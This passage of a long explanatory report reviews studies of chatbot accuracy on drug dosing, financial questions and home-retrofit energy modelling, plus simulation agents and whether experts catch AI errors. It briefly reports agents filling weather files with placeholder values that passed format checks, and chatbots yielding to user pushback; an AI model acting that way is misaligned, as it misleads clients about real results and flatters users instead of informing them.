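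One of Claude's answers about the two-year-old also contained an arithmetic mistake. Claude correctly adjusted the machine's setting for the child's body size, 8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 1,390 ml an hour. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of the antibiotic meropenem a day without explaining how it got there. This was a serious underdose, since the researchers' review of the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg for a 10 kg child. Claude also restated its dose as 13 to 17 mg per kg per hour, ten times the correct conversion. Someone who followed that figure would give about 3,100 to 4,100 mg a day, a serious overdose.

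The study has weaknesses that probably exaggerate the disagreement. The prompts asked for a regimen to meet two targets, one four times as high as the other, and a chatbot that aimed for a different one each time would give different doses. The researchers counted a missing answer as disagreement, which counted against Claude when it declined to recommend a dose, although declining may have been the safest reply. Claude's agreement also fell from 69.3% to 27.7% when the reference answer changed from the researchers' consensus to LexiComp. Experts accept a range of doses for such patients, but the researchers consider the variation far beyond what is clinically acceptable.

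### What "57% wrong" means in finance

News reports in September 2026 said that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The reports were based on *Artificial Authority* (2026), a study by Saturn. Saturn is a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in how general-purpose chatbots perform.

Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the company asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, and excluded one retired model from the headline figures. The questions covered topics such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The easiest tested general knowledge without calculation, and the hard ones were multi-part scenarios with precise figures and tax rules that affect one another. The table combines Randall's figures with those in Actuarial Post's *AI models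 give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*.

| Share of answers that failed | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 current models | 57% | 88% |
| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Paid models | 49% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best) | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (second worst) | 73% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst) | 82% | 99% |

To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required for that question. Suppose a question has six requirements and a model meets each one 87% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 43% of the time (0.87⁶), which matches the average pass rate in the study. With twelve requirements and 84% accuracy on each, it would pass 12% of the time, which matches the average for hard questions. The numbers of requirements are invented, but the example shows how a model could meet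 most requirements and still fail most questions.

Most of the failures were omissions. Incomplete answers made up 37.1% of failures and missing figures, limits or deadlines another 18.4%, which together come to about 32 of every 100 answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or three to four of every 100 answers, and outdated guidance made up 2.3% of failures. It is therefore fairer to say the models were "wrong or incomplete 57% of the time" than "wrong 57% of the time". They failed 46% of even the easiest questions, where arithmetic can't have been the problem.

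Omitting a tax deadline can still be expensive, and some of the outright errors were serious. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have cost a saver £17,500. Claude also invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans.

Some models also ranked debts wrongly, advising people to pay off those with the highest interest first, ahead of bills such as rent and council tax. That rule minimises interest, but Actuarial Post notes that following it could lead to eviction or a visit from bailiffs. Someone who used £300 to pay off a credit card charging 25% could save £75 a year in interest but lose their home over the unpaid rent.

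Randall gives no score for human advisers under the same grading, so the study can't show whether an adviser would have given a more complete answer.

### Basic questions and nuanced ones

Experts in the NPR story *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Michigan Public, August 2026) thought AI advice worked best for people with very basic questions and for expert users who supply plenty of data and write detailed prompts. They thought mistakes arise with the many questions in between.

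Part of the disagreement with Saturn comes from the grading. An explanation of how a pension works could satisfy an adviser and still fail Saturn's test because it left out one limit. The experts were also describing in-between questions that are hard because the user has left out facts the answer depends on, whereas Saturn's hard questions were complicated. A complicated question with all the facts may be easier for a chatbot than a short one without them.

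Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told NPR that she had asked an AI model how to structure her firm now that her husband was joining it. The model confidently recommended an S corporation, a type of business with some tax advantages. After she added more information, it recommended an LLC (limited liability company) instead. The missing facts changed the answer, as the heating fuel did for the invented house, and the model had answered without them. Her questioning may also have contributed to the change, because chatbots tend to agree with users who push back. Harrison could tell that the first answer was wrong only because she already knew the subject.

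Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* describes a test of five chatbots and search tools on 15 common money questions. Some of the sources were weak even for simple questions. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit discussion about reducing council tax, and Google's AI Overviews linked to a YouTube video promoting shares. When asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot showed a paid link to a company that buys homes for cash. Which? reports that such companies often pay less than the open market price. Google objected that the test covered only 15 queries.

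### Where rough figures are good enough

The best evidence against the retrofit pattern comes from a study at MIT and Stanford, which Vereckey describes in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. The researchers had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash and simulated the results of following the advice from age 22 to 89. In the simulation, almost everyone over 30 built up a sizeable savings buffer. The models told people to save while working, hold diversified stock funds and take less risk from middle age.

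This advice was useful even though it was about amounts and often answered a vague question. Simple rules work well for long-term saving, much as "choose the largest package" probably works for carbon dioxide. Moderate errors are also less serious in saving than in medicine. If the ideal is to save 15% of income and a chatbot suggests 12%, the user will still retire with four times as much as someone who saves 3% and earns the same return. But an antibiotic dose that is several times too high or too low can harm the patient within days.

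The advice was worse when people's circumstances changed. The models told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings to fall back on, and recommended too little portfolio rebalancing. The advice improved when the researchers wrote detailed prompts that gave the person's age, income and savings, along with assumptions about the economy, but this didn't fully correct the rebalancing advice.

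The wording of the request also affected the result. Following the advice given to women led to about $50,000 (4%) less at age 60 than following the advice given to men. About two-thirds of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest appeared when the researchers labelled the same prompt as coming from a woman. In a test described in the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, seven chatbots gave sound advice overall, but Meta AI steered women towards portfolios with fewer stocks.

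King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) is less favourable. Most of the LLMs tested chose safer portfolios than professional advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility. This is consistent with the MIT result, because the MIT researchers compared the advice with what people already do, and many people save too little or avoid stocks altogether. Advisers' fees also erased much of their advantage. At a 5% annual return, £100,000 grows to about £265,000 in 20 years, but a 1% annual fee would reduce that by about £46,000 to £219,000, slightly more than the largest loss from the chatbots' caution.

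Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, recommends using current models to frame questions, map out options and prepare for a meeting with an adviser, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. These tasks are similar to scoping a retrofit project.

### The three fields side by side

| | Home retrofits | Medicine | Personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers asked | List suitable measures; pick the best package | Convert, adjust or choose a dose; choose a calculator | Answer questions on tax, debt and pensions; advise on saving and investing |
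| What they supplied | A description of the building, and prices in the 400-home test | Every number for children's doses; rules and data for tacrolimus; patient facts and a target for antibiotics | Scenarios with precise figures for hard questions; users' own prompts in the MIT study |
| Proposing | Found most suitable measures but added too many | Nearly always recommended blood tests for antibiotics, but omitted a third of required decisions in cancer work-ups | Sound general suggestions, but often without a limit, deadline or warning |
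| Ranking or choosing | Good on carbon dioxide, near chance on payback | 66.0% on choosing a calculator, against 79.5% for humans | Sometimes put high-interest debts ahead of rent |
| Calculating with inputs supplied | No separate score | 100% for two of three models on children's doses; 72.9% to 91.7% on the tacrolimus protocol | No separate score |
| Figures the model had to find or estimate | Assumed heat loads and savings | Antibiotic doses that varied up to elevenfold | Useful rough advice on saving; 33% for the best model on hard questions |

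The antibiotic study matches the retrofit findings most closely, because the models named the right considerations but chose inconsistent numbers. The calculator study supports the narrower point that choosing a method can be hard even for a model that knows the methods. The tacrolimus results suggest that having the inputs doesn't always make a chatbot reliable, at least when an older model has several conditions to check. The most common fault in Saturn's results was leaving something out, which doesn't support the idea that chatbots mainly list too much. Unlike a list of retrofit measures, which can go on indefinitely, an answer about pension tax has to contain a few particular facts.

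Publication dates are a poor guide to how current these results are. The tacrolimus paper came out in May 2026 but used GPT-4, a model from 2023. The other three medical studies also used models that newer ones have replaced, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models in the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the antibiotic study. The finance results are more recent, although Claude Opus 5 already has a successor.

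The scores for following rules and converting units are probably the most out of date, because the newest models did well on far harder physics calculations. Problems caused by missing facts should decrease more slowly, because even a better model lacks information the user forgot to mention, such as a savings account or a failing kidney.

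## Do specialist training and simulation tools fix the problem?

Instead of relying on a chatbot's guess at the savings, developers can train a model on the results of many simulations or connect it to a simulator that calculates the savings for the house in question. In tests, both methods remove much of the error. But neither gives the model a local installer's price or facts about the house that the owner hasn't mentioned.

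### Training on half a million simulated homes

The main example of specialist training is the small retrofit model that came up in earlier sections. Shu, Yeganeh and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Expertise Gap in Residential Building Energy Retrofits*, describe how they built it from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. (This is the April revision of their February paper.)

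The researchers took 538,416 modelled homes from ResStock and used EnergyPlus to simulate nine measures: wall insulation, roof insulation, new windows, air sealing, a heating and cooling upgrade, solar panels, efficient appliances, new lighting and a heat-pump water heater. They calculated costs with fixed formulas. Air sealing, for example, cost $11.80 per m² of floor, and wall insulation cost $150.40 per m² of wall. They then ranked the measures for each home, once by carbon dioxide saved and once by discounted payback.

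A program turned each home into a training example in ordinary language. Each example paired a description of the home with an answer listing the three best measures and their costs and savings. The description used one of 14 sentence patterns and gave 21 facts an owner would probably know, such as the home's age, floor area and heating fuel. The researchers set aside 2,000 homes for testing and trained the model on the other 536,416.

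They used a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of these numbers, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

new matrix = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. Multiplying B by A gives a correction the same size as W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, but at the researchers' rank of 16, B and A together contain only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The correction can't take every possible form, but it is often enough for a narrow task. The setting α controls the correction's strength, and the researchers set it to 32, twice the rank, which doubled the correction.

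During training, the model predicted the answer from a description, and the training program adjusted B and A to make the correct answer more likely. One graphics processor was enough for this training. The table shows how often the model's three recommendations included the best measure after training.

| Top-3 hit rate | Complete description | Up to 40% of the less essential facts removed |
|---|---|---|
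| Carbon dioxide, before training | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| Carbon dioxide, after training | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Discounted payback, before training | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| Discounted payback, after training | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Three measures chosen at random | 33% | 33% |

The improvement is largest on payback, where the general-purpose chatbots did worst in the 400-home test, although the scores from the two tests aren't comparable.

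### How much did the model learn about each house?

Random choice is a weak baseline here because a model could score well on payback by recommending lighting and solar panels to everyone.

The paper's own cost formulas suggest that lighting would usually come first. If the old lights in the invented house use 800 kWh a year, the upgrade cuts that to 47%, which saves 424 kWh, or about $64 a year. The $173 lighting then pays for itself in three years, even with discounting. This ignores the heat that the old lamps gave off. To pay for itself in three years, the $1,770 air sealing would have to save $626 a year, about 70% of the heating bill. Solar panels on a 100 m² roof, at about $18,200, would have to save about $6,450 a year.

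If lighting has the shortest payback in 85% of homes, recommending lighting, solar panels and air sealing to everyone would score at least 85%. Most of the trained model's 93.3% would then require no information about the individual house. Shu and colleagues report how often each measure appears among the best three, but not how often it comes first, and they didn't score a fixed list. Scoring one would only require counting how often each measure comes first in the 2,000 test homes.

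A correct answer on payback may also be of little use to the owner. In this example, that answer is new lighting, which saves $64 a year, while the heat pump saves $600. New lighting also wouldn't help someone who asked how to cut a heating bill.

The evidence that the model learned something about individual homes is stronger for carbon dioxide. Solar panels, water heaters and heating and cooling upgrades took 70% of the top-three places. If they also came first in 70% of homes, always recommending those three would score 70%, well below the model's 98.9%. The fixed list could score higher, since these measures may come first in more than 70% of homes.

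When the model had less information, its payback score fell by only 0.1 points. Shu and colleagues take the results with missing facts as a sign of robustness, but the small drop could mean either that the model fills gaps well or that the missing facts rarely affect which measure is best. A fixed list of measures would lose nothing, because it never uses the information.

Some details of the scoring also favour the trained model. The hit rate counts only answers in the required format, and the trained model produced fewer of these than the untrained one. If 10% of the trained model's answers were unusable (an invented figure), counting them as misses would reduce its hit rate from 93.3% to 84%. The researchers say these failures were mostly about formatting, which should be easy to fix.

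The figures beside the recommendations are a bigger concern. The model's interface shows homeowners a cost, a saving and a payback period for each measure. The paper's abstract says that training reduced the error in predicted carbon dioxide savings about tenfold and the errors in energy savings and cost several-fold. It doesn't claim any improvement for payback periods, and the results section of the revised paper gives scores only for the choice of measures. Even a fivefold reduction in error, for example from 300% to 60%, could leave figures that mislead a homeowner.

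The test homes also came from the same simulations, cost formulas and sentence patterns as the training homes, so the test measures how well the model reproduces the simulator's answers for typical descriptions. The model would probably reproduce the simulator's mistakes too, such as any overestimate of what wall insulation saves. The paper's price database is dated 2018, and new prices would require more training or retrieval, which Shu and colleagues suggest for local energy prices and updated product data.

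A language model may not be the best tool for the ranking. Shu and colleagues argue that conventional prediction models need expert inputs, but homeowners know the 21 facts the paper uses. A chatbot could ask for those facts and pass them to a conventional model, such as the gradient-boosted trees that outperformed LLMs on the New York audits. The paper doesn't compare its language model with a conventional one.

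### From a description to a simulation

A chatbot connected to EnergyPlus can calculate savings for a particular building. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* lists several systems for this, including EPlus-LLM, a model trained to write EnergyPlus input files, and EnergyPlus-MCP, which connects a chatbot to the program.

Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Automated building energy modeling for energy retrofits*, carried out the whole process on a real building, a University of Cambridge office from 2016 with gas boilers. Their system, Data2BEM, divides the work among four agents that run on GPT-4. One finds information, one writes code, one reviews the work and one analyses the results. They work in this order:

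1. **Shape.** The agents read the outline of each floor from the architect's drawings and write code that creates its walls, windows, floor and roof. They take insulation values from the design documents.
2. **Equipment and use.** They add the 240 kW boiler, pumps and radiators, then the number of occupants, their working hours and a weather file.
3. **Calibration.** A search program varies ten uncertain inputs, such as the indoor temperature, and runs EnergyPlus repeatedly until the simulated heating is close to the measured heating.
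4. **Retrofit.** The agents replace the boiler with a heat pump and run EnergyPlus again.
5. **Report.** They subtract one result from the other and describe the difference.

The calibrated simulation was close enough to the building's real heating use to meet the accuracy guideline of ASHRAE, an American engineering society. Its bias was 2.91%, so overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. The typical error for a single period was 13.9% of average use. Both figures are needed because a simulation that is 50% too high in January and 50% too low in February could have no bias.

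Data2BEM took 48 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for an experienced modeller and 32 hours for a junior one. Only one person did the work at each level, so the comparison is rough. The building also had unusually good records. Lu and colleagues warn that incomplete documents could require manual work.

The paper doesn't report how often a person had to correct the agents. It reports no manual adjustments to the building's shape, but the user made several expert decisions. The user chose which inputs to calibrate and the permitted range for each, gave detailed settings for the search program, and specified the heat pump's size and efficiency. The researchers also found that the code-writing agent often needed worked examples, and that without them its frequent errors spread to later steps.

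Newer systems need less instruction for standard buildings. BEM-AI, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, can start from a single sentence, according to the lab's *New AI Bot Offers Speedy, Revenue-Saving Building Energy Modeling* (2026). In one test, the researchers asked what a medium-sized office in Tampa would save if its window-to-wall ratio fell by 10%. A planning agent split the request into tasks, another agent assigned them to specialist agents for areas such as walls and lighting, and a summary agent reported the saving. So far, BEM-AI covers only commercial buildings in Florida.

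Even that short request is ambiguous. If windows make up 33% of the wall, cutting them by 10% could leave 29.7% or 23%. EnergyPlus will simulate either one correctly, so the agent has to choose or ask which was meant.

These systems mostly save modelling time. Data2BEM calculates what a particular heat pump would save after a user has decided to consider one, but, as *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) points out, it doesn't search for the best design. To rank measures, somebody still has to choose which ones to simulate and get a price for each.

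### A simulation that runs can still be wrong

When a mistake in an input file stops a simulation, the program usually reports an error that an agent can use to fix the file. *Automatic building energy model development and debugging* (2025) describes a system with a debugging agent for this purpose. But if the file is valid and describes the wrong house, EnergyPlus will run the simulation without reporting an error.

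The best evidence on current models comes from industrial air conditioning. Joo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications*, gave eight models plain-language descriptions of 14 systems. The models had to specify the equipment, its connections and its sizes. A program then checked each answer in four stages:

- Does the file have the right form, with physically possible values? This catches errors such as a temperature of 16 °C entered as 16 kelvin, which is −257 °C.
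- Can the program build a simulation from it?
- Does the simulation settle into a steady state?
- Do the resulting temperatures, humidity and air flow match those of a hidden reference model?

For the last stage, the researchers allowed for reasonable differences in design. They varied each size in the reference model by 20% in both directions and accepted results within the resulting range. After a failure at any stage, the language model received the error message and could try again, up to three times.

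| Share of 70 trials that matched the reference | First attempt | After up to three repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.0% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4% | 7.1% |

Every model except the smallest produced a simulation that could be built in at least 98.6% of trials and that settled in at least 80% of trials, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have looked nearly as good as Claude Opus 5.5 on a test that checked only for successful runs. One simulation ran normally and included every type of equipment in the reference, but its supply air was 18.8 °C too warm.

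Some models failed because they applied a rule to the wrong systems, an error similar to using a real figure in the wrong case. The instructions included a special rule for sizing a heater under certain conditions. Three other systems had similar air flows and temperatures but needed the standard size. When models applied the special rule to these systems, the heaters they sized overheated the air.

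The scores after repairs are probably higher than an ordinary user would get. When a simulation ran but its result didn't match the reference, the error message included the range the result should have fallen in, which nobody knows for a real retrofit. Users do get messages about ordinary software errors, though, so the first-attempt scores are probably too low. Some models also lost attempts because their answers reached a length limit. Of the 93 trials that ended with a working simulation but no match, 73 included at least one answer that had been cut off.

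Home heating should be easier than most of these systems. Nine of the 14 systems included a working desiccant rotor, a turning wheel that takes moisture out of the air, and small errors in sizing the rotor can change the whole result. The models matched the reference in 56% of trials with a working rotor and 85% of those without one. But the reference was a simulation, so a match doesn't show that the result would agree with real measurements.

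Errors that don't stop a simulation are also common in mechanical engineering. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), eight leading open-weight models produced simulations that didn't run in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained a hard-to-detect physical error. The best proprietary model also found errors in the researchers' own tasks and solutions, about as many as it made itself on two of the benchmark's levels.

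An agent may also fail to run the simulation. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude and GPT agents on real building engineering tasks, one of which required the simulation software EnergyPlus. The Claude agents found a copy on the computer and scored full marks in every run with clear instructions. The GPT agents used simpler models of their own instead. In a task that required weather data, agents in nine runs without network access filled the files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks. The missing access wasn't the agents' fault, but a client could have mistaken the files for real results.

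### What a simulator can't correct

| Fault | Does a simulator fix it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong multiplication or division | Yes, if the program does the whole calculation |
| Adding the separate savings from insulation and a heat pump | Yes, if the agent simulates them together |
| Guessing that insulation saves 30% | Mostly, but the result depends on the description of the house |
| Wrong heating fuel, insulation or indoor temperature | No |
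| Wrong energy price or installation cost | No |
| Leaving out the best measure | No |
| Misreading the output | No |

The Cambridge result shows how much the estimated saving depends on the inputs. Using the efficiency of 3.5 that the user had specified, Data2BEM estimated that the heat pump would reduce the annual energy cost from £16,164 to £9,026, a saving of £7,138. At an efficiency of 2.5, the heat pump would use 40% more electricity and cost about £12,637 a year to run, which would halve the saving to about £3,527.

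Energy prices matter just as much. If the boiler was 90% efficient, the two costs imply that electricity cost about 2.2 times as much per kWh as gas. If it cost four times as much, the heat pump would be slightly more expensive to run than the boiler. The close match with measured heating doesn't show which price or efficiency is right, because the measurements came from the building before any retrofit.

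The comparison also leaves out the purchase price, so it doesn't give a payback period. EnergyPlus doesn't provide the price of a heat pump for a particular building. Li and colleagues, who collected the widely varying retrofit costs described earlier, call modelling such costs one of the greatest challenges in planning investment in buildings.

Calibration can even hide mistakes, because different descriptions of a house can produce the same heating bill. Here are two invented houses on a day when it is 7 °C outside.

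| | Leaky house at 19 °C | Tighter house at 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Heat lost through walls, roof and windows | 120 W per °C | 120 W per °C |
| Heat lost through air leaks | 80 W per °C | 40 W per °C |
| Difference between indoors and outdoors | 12 °C | 15 °C |
| Heating needed | 2,400 W | 2,400 W |
| Saving if air sealing halves the leaks | 20% | 12.5% |

A calibration program given only the heating use can't tell these houses apart. If it picks the leaky one when the owner has the tighter one, it will match the bill perfectly but overstate the saving from air sealing by more than half. A thermometer reading would show which house is the right one. In the Cambridge building, the program adjusted ten inputs to fit one set of heating measurements, so it may have had the same problem.

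An agent can also misread a correct result. EnergyPlus reports energy in joules, and 1 kWh is 3.6 million joules. In the invented house from earlier, air sealing and insulation save 2,000 kWh a year, or 7.2 gigajoules. An agent that misread this as 7.2 megawatt-hours would report a saving of $1,080 a year instead of $300 and a payback period of 4.2 years instead of 15. The mistake is easy to spot if someone compares the saving with the $900 bill. *BEMEval-Doc2Schema* (2026) includes such a plausibility check in the last stage of building energy modelling.

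Other misreadings look more believable. Before running the Cambridge retrofit, Data2BEM had to switch from recording the boiler's energy use to recording the heat pump's electricity. Suppose a building kept a small gas boiler as backup, and an agent left out the heat pump's electricity. If gas use fell by 80%, the agent would report that the heating bill had fallen by 80%.

### Whole professional projects

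Tests of single steps don't show whether an agent can finish an entire job. In building engineering, Buildrix comes closest to testing this. In its first eight tasks, which engineers had already completed in real projects, agents scored an average of 78 out of 100 and the engineers scored 84. An agent took 9 minutes and cost $0.58 on average, while the engineers reported 8 to 160 hours of work.

The agents passed in 79% of runs. The engineers passed in 100%, but this was guaranteed because Jiang and colleagues accepted a task only if the engineer's own result passed. Most of the eight tasks involved operating and controlling buildings, and none involved choosing a retrofit.

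Clear instructions made the biggest difference. The agents passed in 5% of runs with the engineers' original requests, and in 76% after an LLM had questioned the engineers and turned their answers into a full specification. This took an engineer a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions. But much of the improvement came from stating the required file formats. In one task, all nine Claude runs found the right weather data but failed because nobody had asked for coordinate columns. A homeowner's short question is more likely to lack facts about the house than a file format.

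On average, extra advice from the engineers lowered the pass rate from 79% to 68%, although local records had helped with New York's audits and detailed instructions had helped with tacrolimus doses. In a heat-pump modelling task, 15 of the 18 runs that received the engineer's method followed it and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven other runs examined the errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored 99.5 or more.

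*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

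By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Progress has been very fast, but even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on most projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 21.3% even though it matched the reference in nearly every air-conditioning trial, so excellent results on a well-defined simulation task don't guarantee a finished project that a client would accept.

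The index measures the quality of retrofit advice only indirectly. Many of its projects depend on visual design, and one serious flaw can make an otherwise useful piece of work fail. But the projects are in one way easier than advising a homeowner, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that required interaction with people, and every agent received a written brief with all the necessary files. For a retrofit, somebody would first have to inspect the house, find the energy bills and get quotes from installers.

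## Which outputs must an expert check, and does checking work?

A homeowner can act on some of a chatbot's answers without asking anyone, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. Other answers need a measurement, a written quote or a qualified person's approval. Expert review can still miss mistakes. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from an AI system, and even very experienced radiologists do so.

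### From first question to signed contract

| Step | What a chatbot can supply | What somebody must measure, calculate or price | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the options | Measures, and questions to ask about the house | Nothing yet | The owner |
| 2. Describe the house | A checklist of facts to collect | Fuel and yearly use, from bills; insulation, air leaks and damp, on site | An assessor, if the owner can't tell what is in the walls |
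| 3. Make a shortlist | A table of costs, savings and drawbacks that the owner can revise | Savings, calculated from the bills or a simulation | The owner |
| 4. Size the equipment | An explanation of the method and a check of the sums | Heat loss, and the state of existing ducts or radiators | A heating engineer |
| 5. Make sure the work is safe and legal | Questions for each specialist | Moisture, ventilation, structure, electrical capacity, gas appliances | The relevant specialists and the local building department |
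| 6. Get prices | A request for quotes, and a comparison of what each one includes | Written quotes, after a visit | The owner |
| 7. Sign | A list of unclear or missing terms, such as who obtains the permit | The final price and any grant | The owner |

A chatbot can do much of the first three steps, but an expert has to take over at steps 4 and 5 because they depend on information the chatbot can't access.

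A heat pump's size depends on the coldest weather it must handle, so the yearly heat need used in earlier examples isn't enough to choose one. Suppose the invented house loses 100 W of heat for each °C difference between indoors and outdoors. On a night at −10 °C, with 21 °C indoors, it needs 100 × 31 = 3,100 W, or 3.1 kW. A chatbot using a rule of thumb of 70 W per m² would get 10.5 kW for the same house and might recommend the 10 kW model priced earlier at $5,130, rather than the 4 kW model, which costs $4,272 on the same price list. An oversized heat pump tends to switch on and off too often, which wastes energy and wears it out, while an undersized one leaves the house cold.

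Contractors in the US usually calculate the load with Manual J, a method from the trade body ACCA that uses the dimensions and insulation of the actual house. If air sealing and insulation cut the heat loss by a third, the load falls to about 2.1 kW, so an owner who also plans that work should have the heat pump sized for the insulated house.

Moisture problems are harder to foresee from a description. Insulating a wall from the inside leaves its outer part colder, and moisture from damp air can condense there and cause rot or mould. Sealing air leaks also reduces the ventilation that carries moisture away, so PAS 2035, the British specification for home retrofits, covers ventilation as well as insulation. In a tighter house, exhaust gases from a gas boiler or water heater may also flow back into the rooms, so the federal programme behind the Michigan trial described earlier requires crews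 to test such appliances.

Other hazards depend on the work. Solar panels add weight to a roof, so someone has to check that the roof can carry them. A heat pump and an induction range may together need more power than the electrical panel can supply. In Britain, only engineers on the Gas Safe Register may legally work on gas appliances in homes. Permit and licence rules differ from place to place, and a chatbot can give the rules for the wrong place, but it can still help an owner find out which office to call.

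### Which checks come first?

The table ranks the outputs by how much harm a mistake can do and how hard it is to reverse, starting with the worst. The order is a judgement and could differ for a particular house.

| Output | What a mistake can cause | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything about gas or exhaust gases | Poisoning or explosion | No |
| Wiring and electrical capacity | Fire or electric shock | No, if someone is hurt |
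| Changes to the structure, or new loads on it | Collapse, or costly repairs | Sometimes, at great expense |
| Insulation and sealing of damp or poorly ventilated houses | Rot and mould, often hidden for years | Only by removing the work and repairing the damage |
| Compliance with building codes | Work that has to be redone, or trouble selling the house | Usually, at a cost |
| Equipment size | A cold house, or thousands of dollars wasted | Only by replacing the equipment |
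| Price, saving and payback period | A poor investment | Yes, until the owner signs |
| The list of options | Time spent on unsuitable measures | Yes |

Chatbots get prices and savings wrong more often than other figures, but these are fairly low on this list. They are still worth checking before the owner signs, when correcting them costs nothing.

For losses that can be put in dollars, a check is worth paying for if

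p × c × L > K

where p is the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong, c is the chance that the expert notices, L is the loss from acting on the mistake and K is the price of the check. Suppose there is a 20% chance that new lighting for $173 is a waste of money, and an expert would notice 80% of the time. The check prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.8 × $173 = $28, so a $150 visit isn't worth it. If there is a 30% chance that the chatbot has chosen the wrong size of heat pump, and the mistake would cost $3,000, the same calculation gives $720, and a $300 check is a bargain. (All the probabilities are invented.) The formula doesn't help with gas leaks, where the possible loss is somebody's life.

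### Do people notice when the advice is wrong?

c depends on the reviewer, and research on AI advice suggests that it is often low. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest didn't weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

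In experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, 359 people answered reasoning and knowledge questions and could consult ChatGPT. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*. If those rates applied to retrofits, owners would reject only about one in five bad recommendations.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by Valerio Capraro and colleagues in which access to AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. This suggests that people have trouble telling when to ignore AI advice. It doesn't mean that the advice usually makes them less accurate, because the AI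 must have been wrong on most of these questions for accuracy to fall so far.

Expertise helps people check AI output, but not enough to make their checks reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI product.

| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
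|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. The researchers also built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a high error rate for a product in use.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, and explanations don't reliably prevent this. A heat-loss figure, for example, is harder to check than a link because it requires measuring the house. Reviewers may therefore be least critical of hard-to-check outputs, which most need an independent check.

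A trial in real clinics provides some contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a computer analysis couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who hadn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison didn't isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the cases that test whether a reviewer catches errors. Training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from LLMs when they have learned how to use them.

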